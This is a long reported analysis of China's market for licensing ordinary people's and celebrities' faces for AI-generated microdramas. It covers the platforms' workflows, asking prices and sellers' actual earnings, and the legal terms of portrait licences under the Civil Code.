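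The best argument for using a real face is that it keeps a character's appearance consistent. Lin Xi, who runs an AI drama studio, told Beijing Daily that the industry is short of stability rather than faces. In footage made without a fixed reference, she said, a heroine can start an episode with round eyes and end it with narrow ones. Ziming began buying portrait licences after repeated warnings about accidental celebrity lookalikes. He now gets far fewer warnings and believes the licences save him money.

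His claim is plausible at the prices he gives. He puts the cost of a lifelike AI drama of above-average quality at 30,000 to 50,000 yuan, and most licences for an ordinary person's face at several hundred to about 1,000 yuan per drama. At about 1 yuan per second, 1,000 yuan buys about 17 minutes of Seedance footage. A 100-minute series with three to five attempts per shot needs 300 to 500 minutes of footage, so a 1,000-yuan licence would pay for itself if it reduced that footage by 3% to 6%, before counting staff time. But the same licence would take up about 7% of a 15,000-yuan budget.

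It is less clear why a real face should be more stable, since a video model receives an image whether a camera or another model produced it. One possible reason is that photographs of one person are consistent from every angle, while generated views of an invented person may not be. Ziming also finds that real faces give more natural proportions and small expressions. No known test compares licensed photographs with equally careful synthetic character sheets, so the evidence is producers' experience. Some small teams get real faces without buying them, by photographing themselves from several angles.

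The other main argument for using real people's faces is that viewers complain that characters look alike. A viewer surnamed Li told China National Radio that nine out of ten heroines have the same pointed chin and big eyes, and that she had given up on several series because of it. A viewer commenting on a drama that Beijing Daily examined asked why the male lead and his son looked the same. An expert at the Beijing Science Center told the newspaper that training data lean towards attractive faces and that producers then choose the most conventionally attractive results. Photographs of real people could add variety, a benefit that Tech Brew's *Now available to rent* also mentions. According to The Next Web, ActID's marketing chief, Camille Yan, said producers want attractive leads but also distinctive faces, such as those of elderly people.

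Licensing doesn't guarantee variety, though. A Beijing Daily reporter looked through a paid library of "ordinary people" on an AI video platform, whose representative said all the faces were authorised. Many of the men looked extremely alike, even those labelled with different nationalities and ages. Using real people's faces won't add variety if producers keep choosing the same kind of attractive face.

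Sanxing, which makes AI microdramas, thinks producers can do without real faces. It told Li that they can create distinctive characters with careful prompts, varied expressions and detailed modelling. It said they can also generate images repeatedly, add imperfections and keep the recognisable faces. Qidian's artists use a similar approach, and their prompts for one female lead included "increase skin texture" and "preserve natural imperfections". Fang Taozi, a well-known AI character, also began as a written description, which her director turned into images and then retouched, according to 市象. She shows that an invented face can succeed, although viewers have also argued over her resemblance to a celebrity.

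Jiang Ming, a media scholar at Jilin University, lent some support to Sanxing's view in the China National Radio report. He said that when a prompt contains little information, a model tends to produce the most familiar type of character from its training data. If so, much of the sameness comes from haste. Li Tianlong said that factory-style teams can turn out 20 to 30 series a day, which leaves almost no time to design faces. A team of seven making a high-quality drama needs a month or more and spends two to three times as much. So Sanxing's method works without licence fees, but it takes more time and computing power.

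Most producers seem unwilling to pay for either. The director who told Rest of World that most AI dramas use synthetic faces explained, in a remark quoted by The Next Web, that "at the end of the day, cost control is what matters most." Li reports that CCTV found better image generation has further reduced the need for real faces. Licensing unknown people's faces makes most sense for producers like Ziming, who want a lifelike drama and have enough money to care about wasted footage.

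Hongguo's August notice against near-identical faces gives producers a reason to spend more on faces, but complaints continued after it. On 28 November, CCTV's *“刷来刷去，怎么还是这几张脸？”* (2026) described a lively online discussion about physical disgust at "AI faces", although its comments from producers largely repeat the September radio report. Yang Ming said the new rules will lengthen production because his team now has to make characters clearly different from the start. He is considering a library of original characters that his company can reuse across dramas without paying sellers, and he isn't planning to license more people.

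## How a face-licensing platform works, from upload to payment

Producers who want a stranger's face can browse for one on a face-licensing platform. Reports in English name ActID, New Claw, NCAIGC and Mirafans, but New Claw and NCAIGC are almost certainly the same platform. Sixth Tone took its list of NCAIGC, Mirafans and ActID from Southern Metropolis Daily's *人脸生意经再调查* (2026), which lists 新爪AIGC, Mirafans and 元相新生, in that order. 新爪 means "new claw" and AIGC is a common abbreviation for AI-generated content, so NCAIGC looks like "New Claw AIGC" shortened. 元相新生 is ActID's Chinese name, since both articles quote Liu Xiao as the platform's founder.

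### Three platforms

| | ActID | New Claw (NCAIGC) | Mirafans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | March 2026, or 20 May (official launch) | Date unknown; still in public testing in October | Licensing business began in May 2026 |
| Base | Shenzhen | Chengdu | Not given |
| Size | About 800 registered and 300 licensing (July) | 347 faces listed (September) | Over 10,000 users and 3,000 likenesses, by its own count (October) |
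| Lowest price | No known floor; listings from 50 yuan a use | 500 yuan | Same reference prices for everyone, from 500 yuan a month for e-commerce |
| Commission | 10% (July) | Not given | A percentage of each deal, size not given |
| Main promise | A payment for every use | Continuing income, with a separate licence for each project | The person keeps the portrait right, approves the content and shares the income |

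The sizes of New Claw and Mirafans are hard to compare because New Claw's figure counts listings and Mirafans' figures come from its own advertising. In August, 钛媒体's *AI货架上的人脸，100元到10000元*, a feature on a Chinese business site, reported that Mirafans had signed around a thousand people, nearly a hundred of whom had over a million followers. To reach 3,000 likenesses by October, Mirafans must have tripled its roster in under two months or counted people who hadn't signed.

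Accounts of when the trade began also differ. The Next Web dates ActID's launch to March, but Southern Metropolis Daily gives 20 May as the official date. ActID probably opened quietly in March and launched publicly in May. That would fit the account in Beijing News' *AI短剧人脸交易与授权风险调查* (2026), for which a reporter tried the platforms as both buyer and seller. It reports that offers of 100 yuan for a face were already appearing in film-industry chat groups in March and April, and that trading websites opened at about the same time with almost no public notice. Sixth Tone's date of May is roughly when the platforms became visible.

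Mirafans approaches some of its sellers itself. Its owner used to manage online creators, and its head, Chu Ting, calls the business a casting company for the AI era. In May, Chu sent a blogger with a million followers a demo video starring her digital copy and asked whether she would license her face. The blogger replied "Oh," and signed in July, after Joey Wang's AI advertisement came out. Mirafans advertises itself as a way to use faces with consent, but it generated the video before she had agreed to anything. About 70% of the influencers Chu approaches don't sign immediately, and they mostly ask how fans would react.

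### Identity checks and photographs

A seller first proves their identity. New Claw compares the applicant's name, identity-card number and mobile number, and rejects the application if they don't match. The applicant next passes a liveness test, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera. They then sign a consent form for sensitive personal information and fill in a profile. ActID and Mirafans also verify identity and ask for separate consent to the use of facial data.

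These checks tie an account to a real person but don't by themselves prove that the uploaded photographs show that person. Beijing News found pictures with obvious signs of AI generation on a site that Mirafans runs with Huimeng Workshop, a platform for making AI comic-style dramas. A microdrama producer who looked at the listings wondered whether some of the "real actors" existed, or whether somebody had used other people's photographs. The site's staff replied that they had used AI to make matching front, side and back views because some people's photographs varied in style. They said they held identity details and signed licences for everyone listed. A producer can't confirm from the catalogue that these records exist, and a face that AI has redrawn may no longer closely match the person who signed.

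Identity checks don't keep minors out either. When the Beijing News reporter filtered ActID's catalogue by age, he or she found three minors, two aged 16 and one aged 17. Two lawyers told the newspaper that the law requires a parent's consent to the use of facial data only for children under 14, so people aged 16 and 17 can consent on their own. They questioned whether teenagers understand what they are granting and whether platforms should take extra care. New Claw and the Mirafans joint site don't show ages, so buyers can't tell whether those sites list minors too.

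Of the three platforms, only New Claw requires sellers to be photographed in person, which makes it much harder to register with someone else's pictures. By October it had 14 collection points in 11 cities, including Chengdu, Chongqing and Hangzhou, but sellers elsewhere have to travel. Mirafans lets sellers choose between a session of about an hour, which produces seven or eight high-resolution photographs, and uploading three photographs from home.

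Sellers on ActID confirm which files are in their package and which version they are approving, then receive a "digital actor certificate". Liu told Southern Metropolis Daily that the certificate only records that the face is in the library and doesn't give any producer permission to use it.

### Setting the price and the permitted roles

Sellers name their own price, within limits. New Claw sets a minimum of 500 yuan to stop them undercutting one another, and in practice this may work as the standard price. Beijing Daily's *“卖脸”容易注销难！* (2026) describes an unnamed platform where 231 of the 279 faces on display cost exactly 500 yuan. One platform's agreement requires sellers to promise that nobody can license their face for less elsewhere, while the platform itself may change the price.

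Sellers next choose the roles and scenes they will accept. New Claw's options include villains, death scenes, emotional intimacy, sex scenes, revealing clothing and comedy that makes the person look ugly or ridiculous. Producers may use a face only for the kinds of scene its owner has ticked. Southern Metropolis Daily found in a random selection of profiles that many people, old and young, had refused death scenes. ActID's profiles also list content the person refuses.

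By ticking a box, a seller can give up the right to refuse a wide range of requests. Beijing Daily's reporter joined four platforms and read one agreement under which the ticked categories form a "whitelist", and the seller has "no right to refuse again" if a producer's request falls within them. The villain category alone covers gangsters, spies and people having affairs, and the death category covers suicide and playing a corpse. Sellers can still reject requests involving content on a separate sensitive list, such as some medical and financial material, pornographic violence and false advertising.

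Beijing Daily doesn't say whose agreement this was, but the agreement's categories match New Claw's almost word for word. However, New Claw's notice gives sellers 24 hours to confirm each request, and on 8 October the company said every new project, use or user needs fresh authorisation. If the whitelist agreement is New Claw's and is still in force, sellers have already promised to accept the requests they are given 24 hours to confirm. Alternatively, the company may have changed its terms after the September article.

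### The catalogue and the producer's request

New Claw's catalogue works like an online shop. Each profile shows the face from several angles and lists the files' resolution, format and size, descriptions such as "aloof", and suggested genres. The producer chooses a use (video advertising, print modelling, film and drama, or games and animation) and adds the face to a shopping cart. IT之家's *AI短剧爆发带火“人脸授权”，普通人数字肖像价格约每部100元* (2026), which relays a CCTV report, describes buyers choosing by age, gender and style. ActID has those filters too, but buyers can't sort its faces by price.

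Access to ActID's catalogue seems looser than the company has described. Liu told Beijing Daily that only companies ActID had verified could see the library, and that the pictures were watermarked, low-resolution copies. But the Beijing News reporter, who signed in as a producer, could browse and filter faces and did not have to pass an identity check until clicking to sign a contract. Individuals can pass that check with photographs of an identity card, while companies supply a business licence. The watermarks still offer some protection, though someone could try to remove them.

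The next steps differ from platform to platform:

- **New Claw:** The producer pays and submits details of the intended use, and the seller gets a text message. If the seller confirms within 24 hours, the system issues an authorisation document and unlocks the files. If the seller refuses or doesn't answer, staff refund the full payment.
- **ActID:** The producer sends the script and signs a purchase agreement for that project. The seller then decides whether to sign a separate confirmation. Once the producer has met the payment conditions and the request has passed a review, the platform issues a licence certificate for the project and releases the full files.
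- **Mirafans' joint site:** The producer adds a salesperson on the messaging app WeChat. Staff pass the story and role to the seller and obtain a signed authorisation. After payment they deliver costume photographs, selfies and audition material in several styles. Sellers also help promote the finished drama for no extra fee.

New Claw treats silence as a refusal, which protects sellers who miss the deadline. But the deadline gives them little time to judge a project, and they depend on the producer to describe it honestly. ActID's sellers should know more before deciding because the producer has to supply a script. However, this is Liu's account of his own system, and only a few sellers had been through it by July.

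The streaming service iQiyi runs a similar catalogue for celebrities. It announced its "AI artist library" on 20 April with more than 100 performers, and the library had 118 by 20 August. Producers submit a project, and the performer's side decides whether to take part. Chao News' *开价数百到上千元 AI短剧催生“买脸”生意* (2026) reports that several actors named online as members, including Yu Hewei and Zhang Ruoyun, denied signing any AI licence. An actor can apparently join such a library, or appear to have joined, without licensing anything.

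### Files, payment and commission

The producer needs the authorisation document to show that it can legally use the face if a distributor asks. Tan Runhua, a partner in a company that has made over a thousand low-budget AI comic-style dramas, told 钛媒体 that since the Spring Festival distributors had sent back 10% to 20% of its projects over suspected use of real people's likenesses. A licence doesn't guarantee approval, because the character's face can still drift from the licensed one.

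Once the producer has downloaded the files, the platform can't easily see what happens to them. Staff at one platform told Beijing Daily that they add a digital fingerprint to faces so they can trace suspicious videos later. Liu said that if a producer oversteps the licence, ActID uses the signed documents to demand that it stop. But somebody has to notice the breach first, and the microdrama actor Guo Chao, who has no plans to license his face, said he could hardly watch every drama to find out where it had been used.

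Platforms take a cut of each licence fee. Sixth Tone, citing CCTV, reports that they keep about 30%, while ActID took 10% in July. On a 500-yuan licence, the seller would keep about 350 yuan at the first rate and 450 at the second. Both figures could be right, since CCTV was describing platforms in general. The 30% may be New Claw's rate, because the other details in CCTV's description match that platform: a 24-hour deadline, a choice of villain and death roles, a 500-yuan minimum and prices up to 10,000 yuan. No published source confirms this, and ActID could have raised its rate since July.

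Few licences are known to have reached this stage. By July ActID had licensed about ten faces, roughly one for every 30 people who were willing, and they went to two AI productions. In September all three platforms told Beijing News of completed deals or projects in progress, but the newspaper found few of the resulting works in public and couldn't tell whether producers had finished them. Yan Ziqi, a campus blogger with several hundred thousand followers, joined Mirafans in July and got a new licensing deal in early September that was still in progress on 9 October.

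### Direct collection by agents and directors

Many faces are licensed without a platform. Directors, production companies and agents look for them in actors' chat groups and on social media. Chao News saw one group message offering 100 yuan for two or three half-length and full-length photographs, for use in a single named drama. Some agencies include a portrait licence in their contracts with actors. Chen Shi, a director, said these licences can cover ten years or a single project.

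Chen's company mostly uses licensed faces for minor characters. A microdrama may have only five or six leads but needs a dozen to more than twenty supporting characters, so buyers want faces in bulk. An employee of an AI drama company in Hangzhou said the company began buying large numbers of ordinary people's likenesses in March or April. Many of the sellers were students, extras and older women from local neighbourhoods.

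One recruitment agency told Beijing Daily in August that it accepts people aged 15 to 55, with a guardian's signature for minors, and another recruiter accepts people aged 18 to 60. Older faces are also in demand on platforms. The most expensive of the 279 faces that Beijing Daily counted was an elderly man's, priced at 6,000 yuan.

A private deal has fewer steps, but the seller loses most of the platform's checks. There may be no identity check on the buyer, no deadline after which silence counts as a refusal, and no third party with a record of the licence. When a Beijing Daily reporter posed as a willing seller, recruiters usually asked for a bare-faced photograph marked "likeness authorisation" before they would discuss terms. A seller who sends one gives the recruiter a usable picture, and words the recruiter might later present as permission, before seeing a contract. An actress surnamed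 Dan turned down a similar offer, partly because it required photographs from every angle and she didn't know how the buyer would use them.

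## What faces sell for and what sellers earn

Asking prices for an ordinary person's face mostly fall between 100 and 1,500 yuan. Platforms and recruiters advertise these prices, but there is much less evidence about what sellers earn. It suggests that most sellers on the platforms have earned nothing.

### Asking prices

Recruiters who approach people directly make some of the lowest offers. China Business Journal's *素人AI卖脸一年200元* (2026) reports a price of 200 yuan for a year's use of an ordinary person's face. Li Yi, a 29-year-old mother in a small town in Hebei province, licensed her face for a year for 300 yuan, according to 钛媒体's November article *300 元卖掉你的脸，下一秒就成为 AI 短剧主角*.

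On the platforms, ordinary people charge about 100 yuan for a short video and professional actors ask as much as 10,000, according to CCTV's October investigation, *“3天赚上千元”？* (2026). 快科技's *AI时代真人脸更值钱了！一银行职员3天卖脸7次赚2500元* (2026) reports that producers who need a crowd can buy a package of up to 50 ordinary people's faces for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan.

| Seller | What the buyer gets | Asking price, yuan | Source |
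|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | One short video | About 100 | CCTV |
| Person on ActID | One episode | 99–500 | July reports |
| Person on ActID | One use | 50–99,999, mostly in the hundreds | Beijing News |
| Person on New Claw | Up to 50 print images for one project, over two years | From 500 (10 an image) | Beijing News |
| Person on New Claw | One drama or game, with no time limit | 500–10,000 | Southern Metropolis Daily |
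| Person on Mirafans | One drama | 1,000 | Southern Metropolis Daily |
| Person on Mirafans | One commercial | 1,500 | Southern Metropolis Daily |
| Unknown face | One project | 500–1,500 | Tang |
| Minor actor or influencer | One project | 3,000–5,000 | Tang |
| Ordinary person | One year | 200–300 | China Business Journal; 钛媒体 |
| Little-known actor | One year | 500–1,000 | Chao News; 钛媒体 |
| Little-known actor or ordinary person | Use for life | 500–1,500 | Chao News |
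| 50 people in bulk | One drama, with perpetual use | 10,000 (200 each) | Tang |

### Why these prices are hard to compare

These prices use different units, some of which are ambiguous. At 99 yuan an episode, ActID's lowest rate in July, a face in every episode of a 60-episode series would cost 5,940 yuan, more than Tang's rate for a minor actor for a whole project. CCTV's 100 yuan is a price per *bu*, a Chinese measure word for a complete work of any length. CCTV applies it to short videos, but 愛傳媒's *AI短劇掀「賣臉」新生意 普通人一張臉470元、專業演員最高數千元* (2026), a Taiwanese article that relays an earlier CCTV report, applies it to dramas too. So 100 yuan may pay for a face in a one-minute clip or a two-hour series.

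Prices per "use" are also unclear because the definition of a use varies. On the site that Mirafans runs with Huimeng Workshop, one use means one drama, in which the face can appear any number of times, Beijing News found. A talent agency told Song Si, a 26-year-old microdrama actress, that each episode would count as a use, so a 100-episode drama would pay 100 fees, according to 钛媒体. At 100 yuan a use, a seller would earn 100 yuan from that drama under the site's rule and 10,000 under the agency's.

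Prices for perpetual licences can also be misleading because the licences differ in scope. New Claw's drama licence and Tang's package of 50 faces have no end date, but each covers a single drama. The lifetime buyouts in recruitment posts seem to cover future work as well, yet they can cost the same 500 yuan.

For a busy buyer, a yearly licence can be far cheaper than paying for each use. An employee of an influencer agency told 钛媒体 that agencies buy many ordinary faces for 200 to 1,000 yuan and reuse them throughout the year, at almost no cost per video. The employee showed how AI makes a sales video in ten minutes for under 10 yuan. If an agency used a 300-yuan face in 100 such videos, the licence would add 3 yuan to the cost of each.

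Some fees also pay for more than photographs. Li Yi had to supply one or two short videos and a voice recording.

Sellers set their own prices, so many are little more than guesses. On the joint site, Beijing News found an influencer with 464,000 followers asking for 500 yuan and another with 154,000 asking for 2,000. One ActID listing, possibly a test or an unfinished profile, was priced at 99,999 yuan a use. New Claw's catalogue also understates some prices, since an actor listed at 6,000 yuan cost 10,000 for a drama or a game.

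Some recruiters set the price themselves. They sort faces by looks into five grades, from A+ to C, and pay by grade, 愛傳媒 reports, citing an investigation by the Chinese outlet Haibao News.

### What sellers have received

The trade's best-known success story is a young bank employee who earned nearly 2,500 yuan in three days. A friend suggested that he list his face on New Claw because he was handsome, and one company licensed it seven times at 500 yuan each, according to 快科技. A 30% commission on the 3,500 yuan total would have left him 2,450, which is further evidence that the 30% rate CCTV reported is New Claw's.

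The story comes from New Claw's founder, Yu Zilin, who has an interest in attracting sellers, but his own totals show how unusual it was. In its first two months online, New Claw arranged nearly 70 deals worth about 40,000 yuan in total, or roughly 570 yuan each. The bank employee made seven of them. Even if every other deal was with a different person, only about 64 people had sold their faces through New Claw by late August.

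New Claw listed 347 people's faces in September, so more than four in five of those people had sold nothing by late August, though some may have just joined. Dividing the 40,000 yuan equally among all 347 would give each person about 115 yuan, or 80 after commission.

These sums are tiny compared with the AI microdrama market, which DataEye estimated passed 22 billion yuan in the first five months of 2026, IT之家 reports. At that pace, New Claw and its sellers together took in about 5 yuan for every million yuan of the market.

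ActID's July figures allow a similar calculation.

About 300 people on ActID were willing to license their faces, and producers had chosen about ten of them. Suppose each of the ten received 5,000 yuan, the highest fee in the July reports.

- The ten would have received 10 × 5,000 = 50,000 yuan.
- The average for all 300 would be 50,000 / 300 ≈ 167 yuan, or 150 after ActID's 10% commission.
- The other 290 people would have received nothing.

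The calculation assumes that producers licensed each face only once, for a flat fee. The 5,000-yuan fee is generous, since most ActID listings are priced far lower. At 99 yuan each, the average would be just over 3 yuan. Payment by the episode could raise it. If all ten faces appeared in 100 episodes at 500 yuan each, the average would be about 1,667 yuan. Each of the ten would then have earned 50,000 yuan, and no report describes an ordinary seller earning close to that much. The typical seller would earn nothing under any of these assumptions.

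### The October investigations

On 12 October, Southern Metropolis Daily reported that many people in the platforms' user groups said they had not received a single order since uploading their faces. Staff had told users that the company would try to connect them with more producers. Neither this article nor Sixth Tone's English article gives an example of a platform refusing to pay for a completed deal, although Sixth Tone's statement that many users "have not received remuneration" could suggest that platforms were withholding fees.

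The newspaper didn't count the sellers whose faces hadn't sold, and disappointed people may post more often than satisfied ones. But ActID's founder, Liu Xiao, told the newspaper that producers' demand was small and that ActID couldn't guarantee everyone an order. He had reason to describe demand as strong, so his account is better evidence than the complaints.

CCTV followed a day later. Its reporters tested several platforms that had introduced face licensing in May and June, but didn't measure people's earnings. They mainly offered a reason for the weak demand. Zheng, the head of AI production at a film and television company, told them that producers pay for a real face only when a director thinks it suits a character. He said ordinary people had little chance.

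Wang Jinlin, a model in the southern city of Guilin, licensed her face on ActID in May, but by mid-October no studio had asked for it. She told Sixth Tone that buyers typically offer a single payment of 500 to 1,000 yuan for commercial use. She thought few companies were making lifelike AI videos, but AI titles were plentiful, so it is more likely that few producers were willing to pay for a face.

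Wang also joined because she hoped that having her portrait on record would expose unauthorised copies and make creators apply to use it. ActID encourages this hope by advertising free "insurance" for people's portraits. If the protection works, someone like Wang could benefit from joining even if she gets no orders for a year.

Private recruiters offer less than many platform listings, but the money is more certain. Li Yi's 300 yuan was for taking the pictures and signing the contract, whether or not viewers saw her face. She expected the job to take under half an hour. In the ActID illustration, a person's average income was only 150 yuan after commission, even at the highest reported fee. In exchange for the more certain payment, Li gave the buyer a year's use of her face, while someone on ActID can decide on each project separately.

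Li used to earn extra money by posting favourable reviews and photographs of products. That work had become scarcer because, she said, brands were using AI to promote their goods. She had already sent merchants so many pictures of herself that she saw little point in worrying about misuse.

Promises of larger or continuing payments are less reliable. Some recruiters advertise for "AI digital artists" and offer a guaranteed income plus a share of a drama's revenue in return for a multi-year licence. The Haibao News investigation, as relayed by 愛傳媒, found that the recruiters don't always keep these promises.

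### Why celebrities command more

Several well-known performers had licensed their portraits by the end of August, although an employee of an AI drama company in Hangzhou had told Chao News in June that major stars would never do so.

- **Joey Wang** licensed her younger likeness for *Tianxia*, a game by the Chinese company NetEase. The parties didn't disclose the fee, but media reports put it at a seven-figure sum for three years, according to Tang.
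- **Lawrence Ng**, a 62-year-old Hong Kong actor, licensed his younger likeness for an AI production. The Standard reports that he was pleased with the result and believes AI performances can coexist with live acting.
- **Qi Wei** appears as an AI avatar, Han Qingxia, in an animated series that she also produces, according to Li.
- **You Benchang**, a veteran actor, authorised an AI drama to use his likeness and voice before he died.

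Of these deals, only Wang's has a reported price. If that price was at least a million yuan, she receives at least 333,000 yuan a year, more than 600 times the 500 yuan a year that directors have offered little-known actors.

Part of the difference comes from competition. A producer who wants Joey Wang's face has to license it, but one who wants an unknown woman of 25 can choose among hundreds of people or use a synthetic face. An employee of an AI comic-drama company told 钛媒体 that preparing the images for an invented character costs several hundred to more than a thousand yuan. Tang's rate for an unknown person, 500 to 1,500 yuan, is close to that, and a producer has little reason to pay an unknown much more than an invented character would cost.

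Famous people also bring an audience. Microdramas earn money from traffic, so even a modest increase in viewers can justify a large fee. Influencers bring smaller audiences, which is probably why Zheng named microdrama influencers alongside celebrities as the people companies want. Mirafans advertises its influencers' reach as a way to make a drama popular.

Brands may also save money by licensing an influencer's face for a few thousand yuan. The agency employee who spoke to 钛媒体 said a filmed sales video by someone with a million followers usually costs tens or even hundreds of thousands. However, viewers may not respond to a digital copy as they do to the person.

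These celebrities also had less to lose than most actors. Tang's casting agent, Liu, warned that established actors lose real roles when they license their faces. That hardly applies to Joey Wang, who has retired, or to Lawrence Ng, because the youthful version of him can play parts that he no longer can. Qi Wei is still working, but as the producer she should have more say over how the series uses her avatar than someone who only sells a licence.

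### Whether a newcomer should sell

Liu advised unknown actors to sell first and called the reasoning simple maths. They earn little anyway, he argued, and prices will fall once the market has enough faces. An early licence could bring a newcomer a first significant payment, and perhaps more work if the AI character becomes popular. Liu works with AI production companies as well as live-action ones, so he may gain when actors take this advice.

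His point about money is reasonable for people at the bottom of the industry. Extras' daily wages had fallen below 100 yuan by July, so a 500-yuan licence would bring in more than five days' wages. But it would be a small sum for actors who still get speaking roles, and an unknown actor may wait months for a buyer.

His price forecast is plausible because supply exceeds demand, but it is unproven. Recruiters were offering 100 yuan in March and April, and in October CCTV still put the price of an ordinary face at about 100 yuan. An ordinary seller would apparently have lost little by waiting a few months.

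Licensing a face is very unlikely to make someone famous, because few titles become hits and producers mostly give bought faces minor parts. Chao News reports that some actors believe being seen in the background will help them get cast, but Dai Zongqi, the Hengdian actress, doubts that anyone looks closely at extras' faces.

If Dai is right, a brief appearance in one AI drama will also do little harm to Xing Tang, the newcomer who worried about giving her face away before audiences had seen her act. Once producers held her likeness, she asked, "what leverage am I left with?" Her leverage depends mainly on how much she licenses. If she licenses her face for a single drama, she can charge more for the next one if she becomes known. If she sells it in a lifetime buyout for 500 to 1,500 yuan, the buyer could keep using it after she became famous without paying her more. Liu's hopeful scenario,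 in which an AI character brings in new offers, also works only if the actress is still free to accept them.

A director once offered Song Si 1,000 yuan a year for her face, plus a share of later fees, according to 钛媒体. She refused because AI characters still looked artificial and she expected actors to outlast them. This year she licensed her face for a year through her talent agency. She had heard of producers using colleagues' faces without permission and had seen celebrities sell theirs. She decided that she couldn't resist the trend and that her AI double might at least help people notice her.

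Other actors still refuse to license their faces. Lawrence, a foreign microdrama actor in China, told Chao News that his face was his core asset, and he adds clauses to his acting contracts to keep it out of AI productions. Newcomers may not be able to insist on such terms, particularly with crews that require a portrait licence before casting them.

A single-drama licence is a reasonable choice for someone like Xing if she needs the money and approves of the role, but it is unlikely to advance her career. A lifetime buyout is a poor choice because it pays about the same and gives away whatever her face may be worth later.

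### New Claw's price floor

Dai compared the trade to a vegetable market without price controls, where sellers undercut one another to clear their stock. New Claw set a 500-yuan minimum to counter undercutting, and it seems to hold prices up. The average deal in the first two months was only about 70 yuan above the minimum, so many people would presumably have asked for less if the platform had let them.

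It also makes each sale worth more. After a 30% commission, a person on New Claw keeps at least 350 yuan per sale. Someone who charges 100 yuan on ActID keeps 90 and would need almost four sales to earn as much. ActID's cheaper listings don't appear to have brought it many more buyers. By July it had licensed about ten faces, while New Claw arranged nearly 70 deals in its first two months. The comparison is rough because ActID's figure counts faces rather than deals, and the platforms may attract different customers.

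However, the price floor can't create demand, and it prevents people with less popular faces from competing on price. If everyone costs 500 yuan, a buyer may as well choose the most attractive person, and one handsome bank employee received about a tenth of New Claw's early deals. Fifty faces for a drama's crowd scenes would cost at least 25,000 yuan on New Claw, but producers can buy a package from another seller for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan. Producers mostly use ordinary people's faces for background parts, so the floor may price New Claw's sellers out of the work they are most likely to get.

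## What a portrait licence grants and how it can end

Under Chinese law, a producer who pays for a face gets permission to use it, while the seller keeps the portrait right. The National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) lists this right among the personality rights, alongside the rights to life, name, reputation and privacy. Under Article 992, nobody can waive, transfer or inherit these rights, but Article 993 allows people to authorise others to use their likeness.

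Article 1013 of the Code lets a company transfer its name to another company, but Article 1018 gives people no such power over their own image. A "lifetime buyout" of a face can therefore be at most a very broad licence.

Zheng Wei, a partner at a Beijing law firm, told Beijing Daily that a seller gives two permissions, one to use the portrait within an agreed scope and another to process facial data, which is sensitive personal information. Several platforms told the newspaper that they only match sellers with buyers and don't trade in faces.

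A producer can own the copyright in a drama without owning any right in the faces in it. Under Article 1019, a copyright holder still needs the portrayed person's consent to publish their image. If a licence ends, the producer may no longer be free to show a series it owns.

### Dai Zongqi's offer

Dai Zongqi, the Hengdian actress, is 33, has screen credits and is signed to a major production house. Until recently she could choose her scripts. In 2026, after weeks without a booking, she was offered 500 yuan by a casting director for a one-year licence to use her face in AI dramas. On the social media app Xiaohongshu, she calculated that this came to 42 yuan a month, or a little over one yuan a day. She asked her followers whether she should sell, and whether she would recognise herself on screen if she did.

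The contract was a standard form. Tang reports that Dai got an indifferent refusal when she asked to go over its terms. "We are expected to just trust that our face will not be misused," Dai said. She called it "exceptionally unfair" that actors also have to find any misuse and deal with it themselves.

Tang doesn't say whether Dai signed. In June Chao News described an actress, under the pseudonym Lin Min, who received the same offer from a director she knew. Like Dai, she had no work at the time, made the same calculation and feared not recognising her own face, and she refused. Lin may well be Dai, so the two accounts should count as one case.

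The Code's general rules on contracts offer some help with standard forms. Article 496 requires whoever supplies the form to point out terms that seriously affect the other side, and to explain them on request. If the supplier doesn't, and the other person fails to notice or understand such a term, that person can argue that the term never became part of the contract. A director who refuses to discuss a licence may therefore weaken it. But Dai would have to make this argument after signing, probably in court, over a fee of 500 yuan.

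### The clauses of a licence

Portrait licences long predate AI video. The China Federation of Literary and Art Circles (CFLAC, 2020) published legal advice in its newspaper telling artists that a licence should state who owns the copyright, who may use the image, which uses are allowed and barred, how long the licence lasts, what it pays, and what happens if someone breaks it.

Those six are enough for a painting or a photograph, which doesn't change once it is finished. A producer with a video model can keep making new scenes from the same few pictures, so the contract also needs terms on alteration, sub-licensing, model training and reporting. The wordings in the table are illustrative and don't come from real contracts.

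| Clause | Vague wording | Precise wording | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "AI and commercial use" | One AI microdrama and its trailers; no product advertising | The vague version gives the producer an argument for using the face in sales videos |
| Works | "The company's productions" | A named title, role and number of episodes | Under the precise version, a sequel needs a new licence |
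| Territory | "All regions" | Mainland China, on named apps | Under the precise version, a dubbed release abroad needs further permission |
| Duration | "Long-term cooperation" | New footage until 31 December 2027; finished episodes may stay online until 31 December 2030 | Clear dates tell both sides when use must stop, but make it harder for the seller to leave early |
| Exclusivity | "Exclusive partner" | Non-exclusive; the seller may act and license elsewhere | The vague version could cost an actor other work |
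| Alteration | "Edits as needed" | Changes to hair and costume only; no ageing, undressing or face blending | The vague version leaves the producer to decide what the character looks like |
| Sub-licensing | "The company and its partners" | The named producer only | Under the precise version, the seller knows who holds the photographs |
| Model training | "AI processing" | Reference images for this drama; no training or fine-tuning | The vague version may leave someone with a model that can generate the seller indefinitely |
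| Forbidden content | "Nothing illegal" | No sex scenes, medical or financial advertising, or invented endorsements | Legal but humiliating scenes remain possible under the vague version |
| Reporting | None | A list of titles, apps and release dates within seven days of each release | Without reports, the seller has to search for the uses |
| Further payment | "The fee covers all uses" | 500 yuan for this drama and 500 for each sequel | Under the vague version, a hit earns the seller nothing more |
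| Liability | "Each side bears its own responsibility" | Removal within 48 hours and 5,000 yuan for each unauthorised work | Under the precise version, the seller can claim an agreed sum without first having to prove a loss |

The clauses on purpose, works and sub-licensing determine how a face can be used and by whom. The intellectual-property lawyer Li Yunkai told the reporter Li Hang that a single authorisation could cover several productions, allow model training and let the buyer sub-license the likeness to third parties. Joanne Kuai, a media scholar writing for the Lowy Institute, asks whether a producer with permission for one advertisement could use the same face in 100 others, or in a political drama. Alona, a foreign microdrama actress in China, told Chao News that she has stayed out of the trade because buyers might pass her face on and it could end up in something illegal.

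Alterations are harder to agree on in advance because neither side knows exactly what the AI will produce. The Next Web reports that Xu Fang, a 21-year-old model in Shanghai, won't license his face because he doesn't know how AI might change it or whether it could show him in a degrading way. Zheng suggests that producers ask the seller to confirm again before they substantially change the seller's appearance or add content they hadn't disclosed at signing. This would protect sellers better than a list of banned changes, which couldn't cover every possible change.

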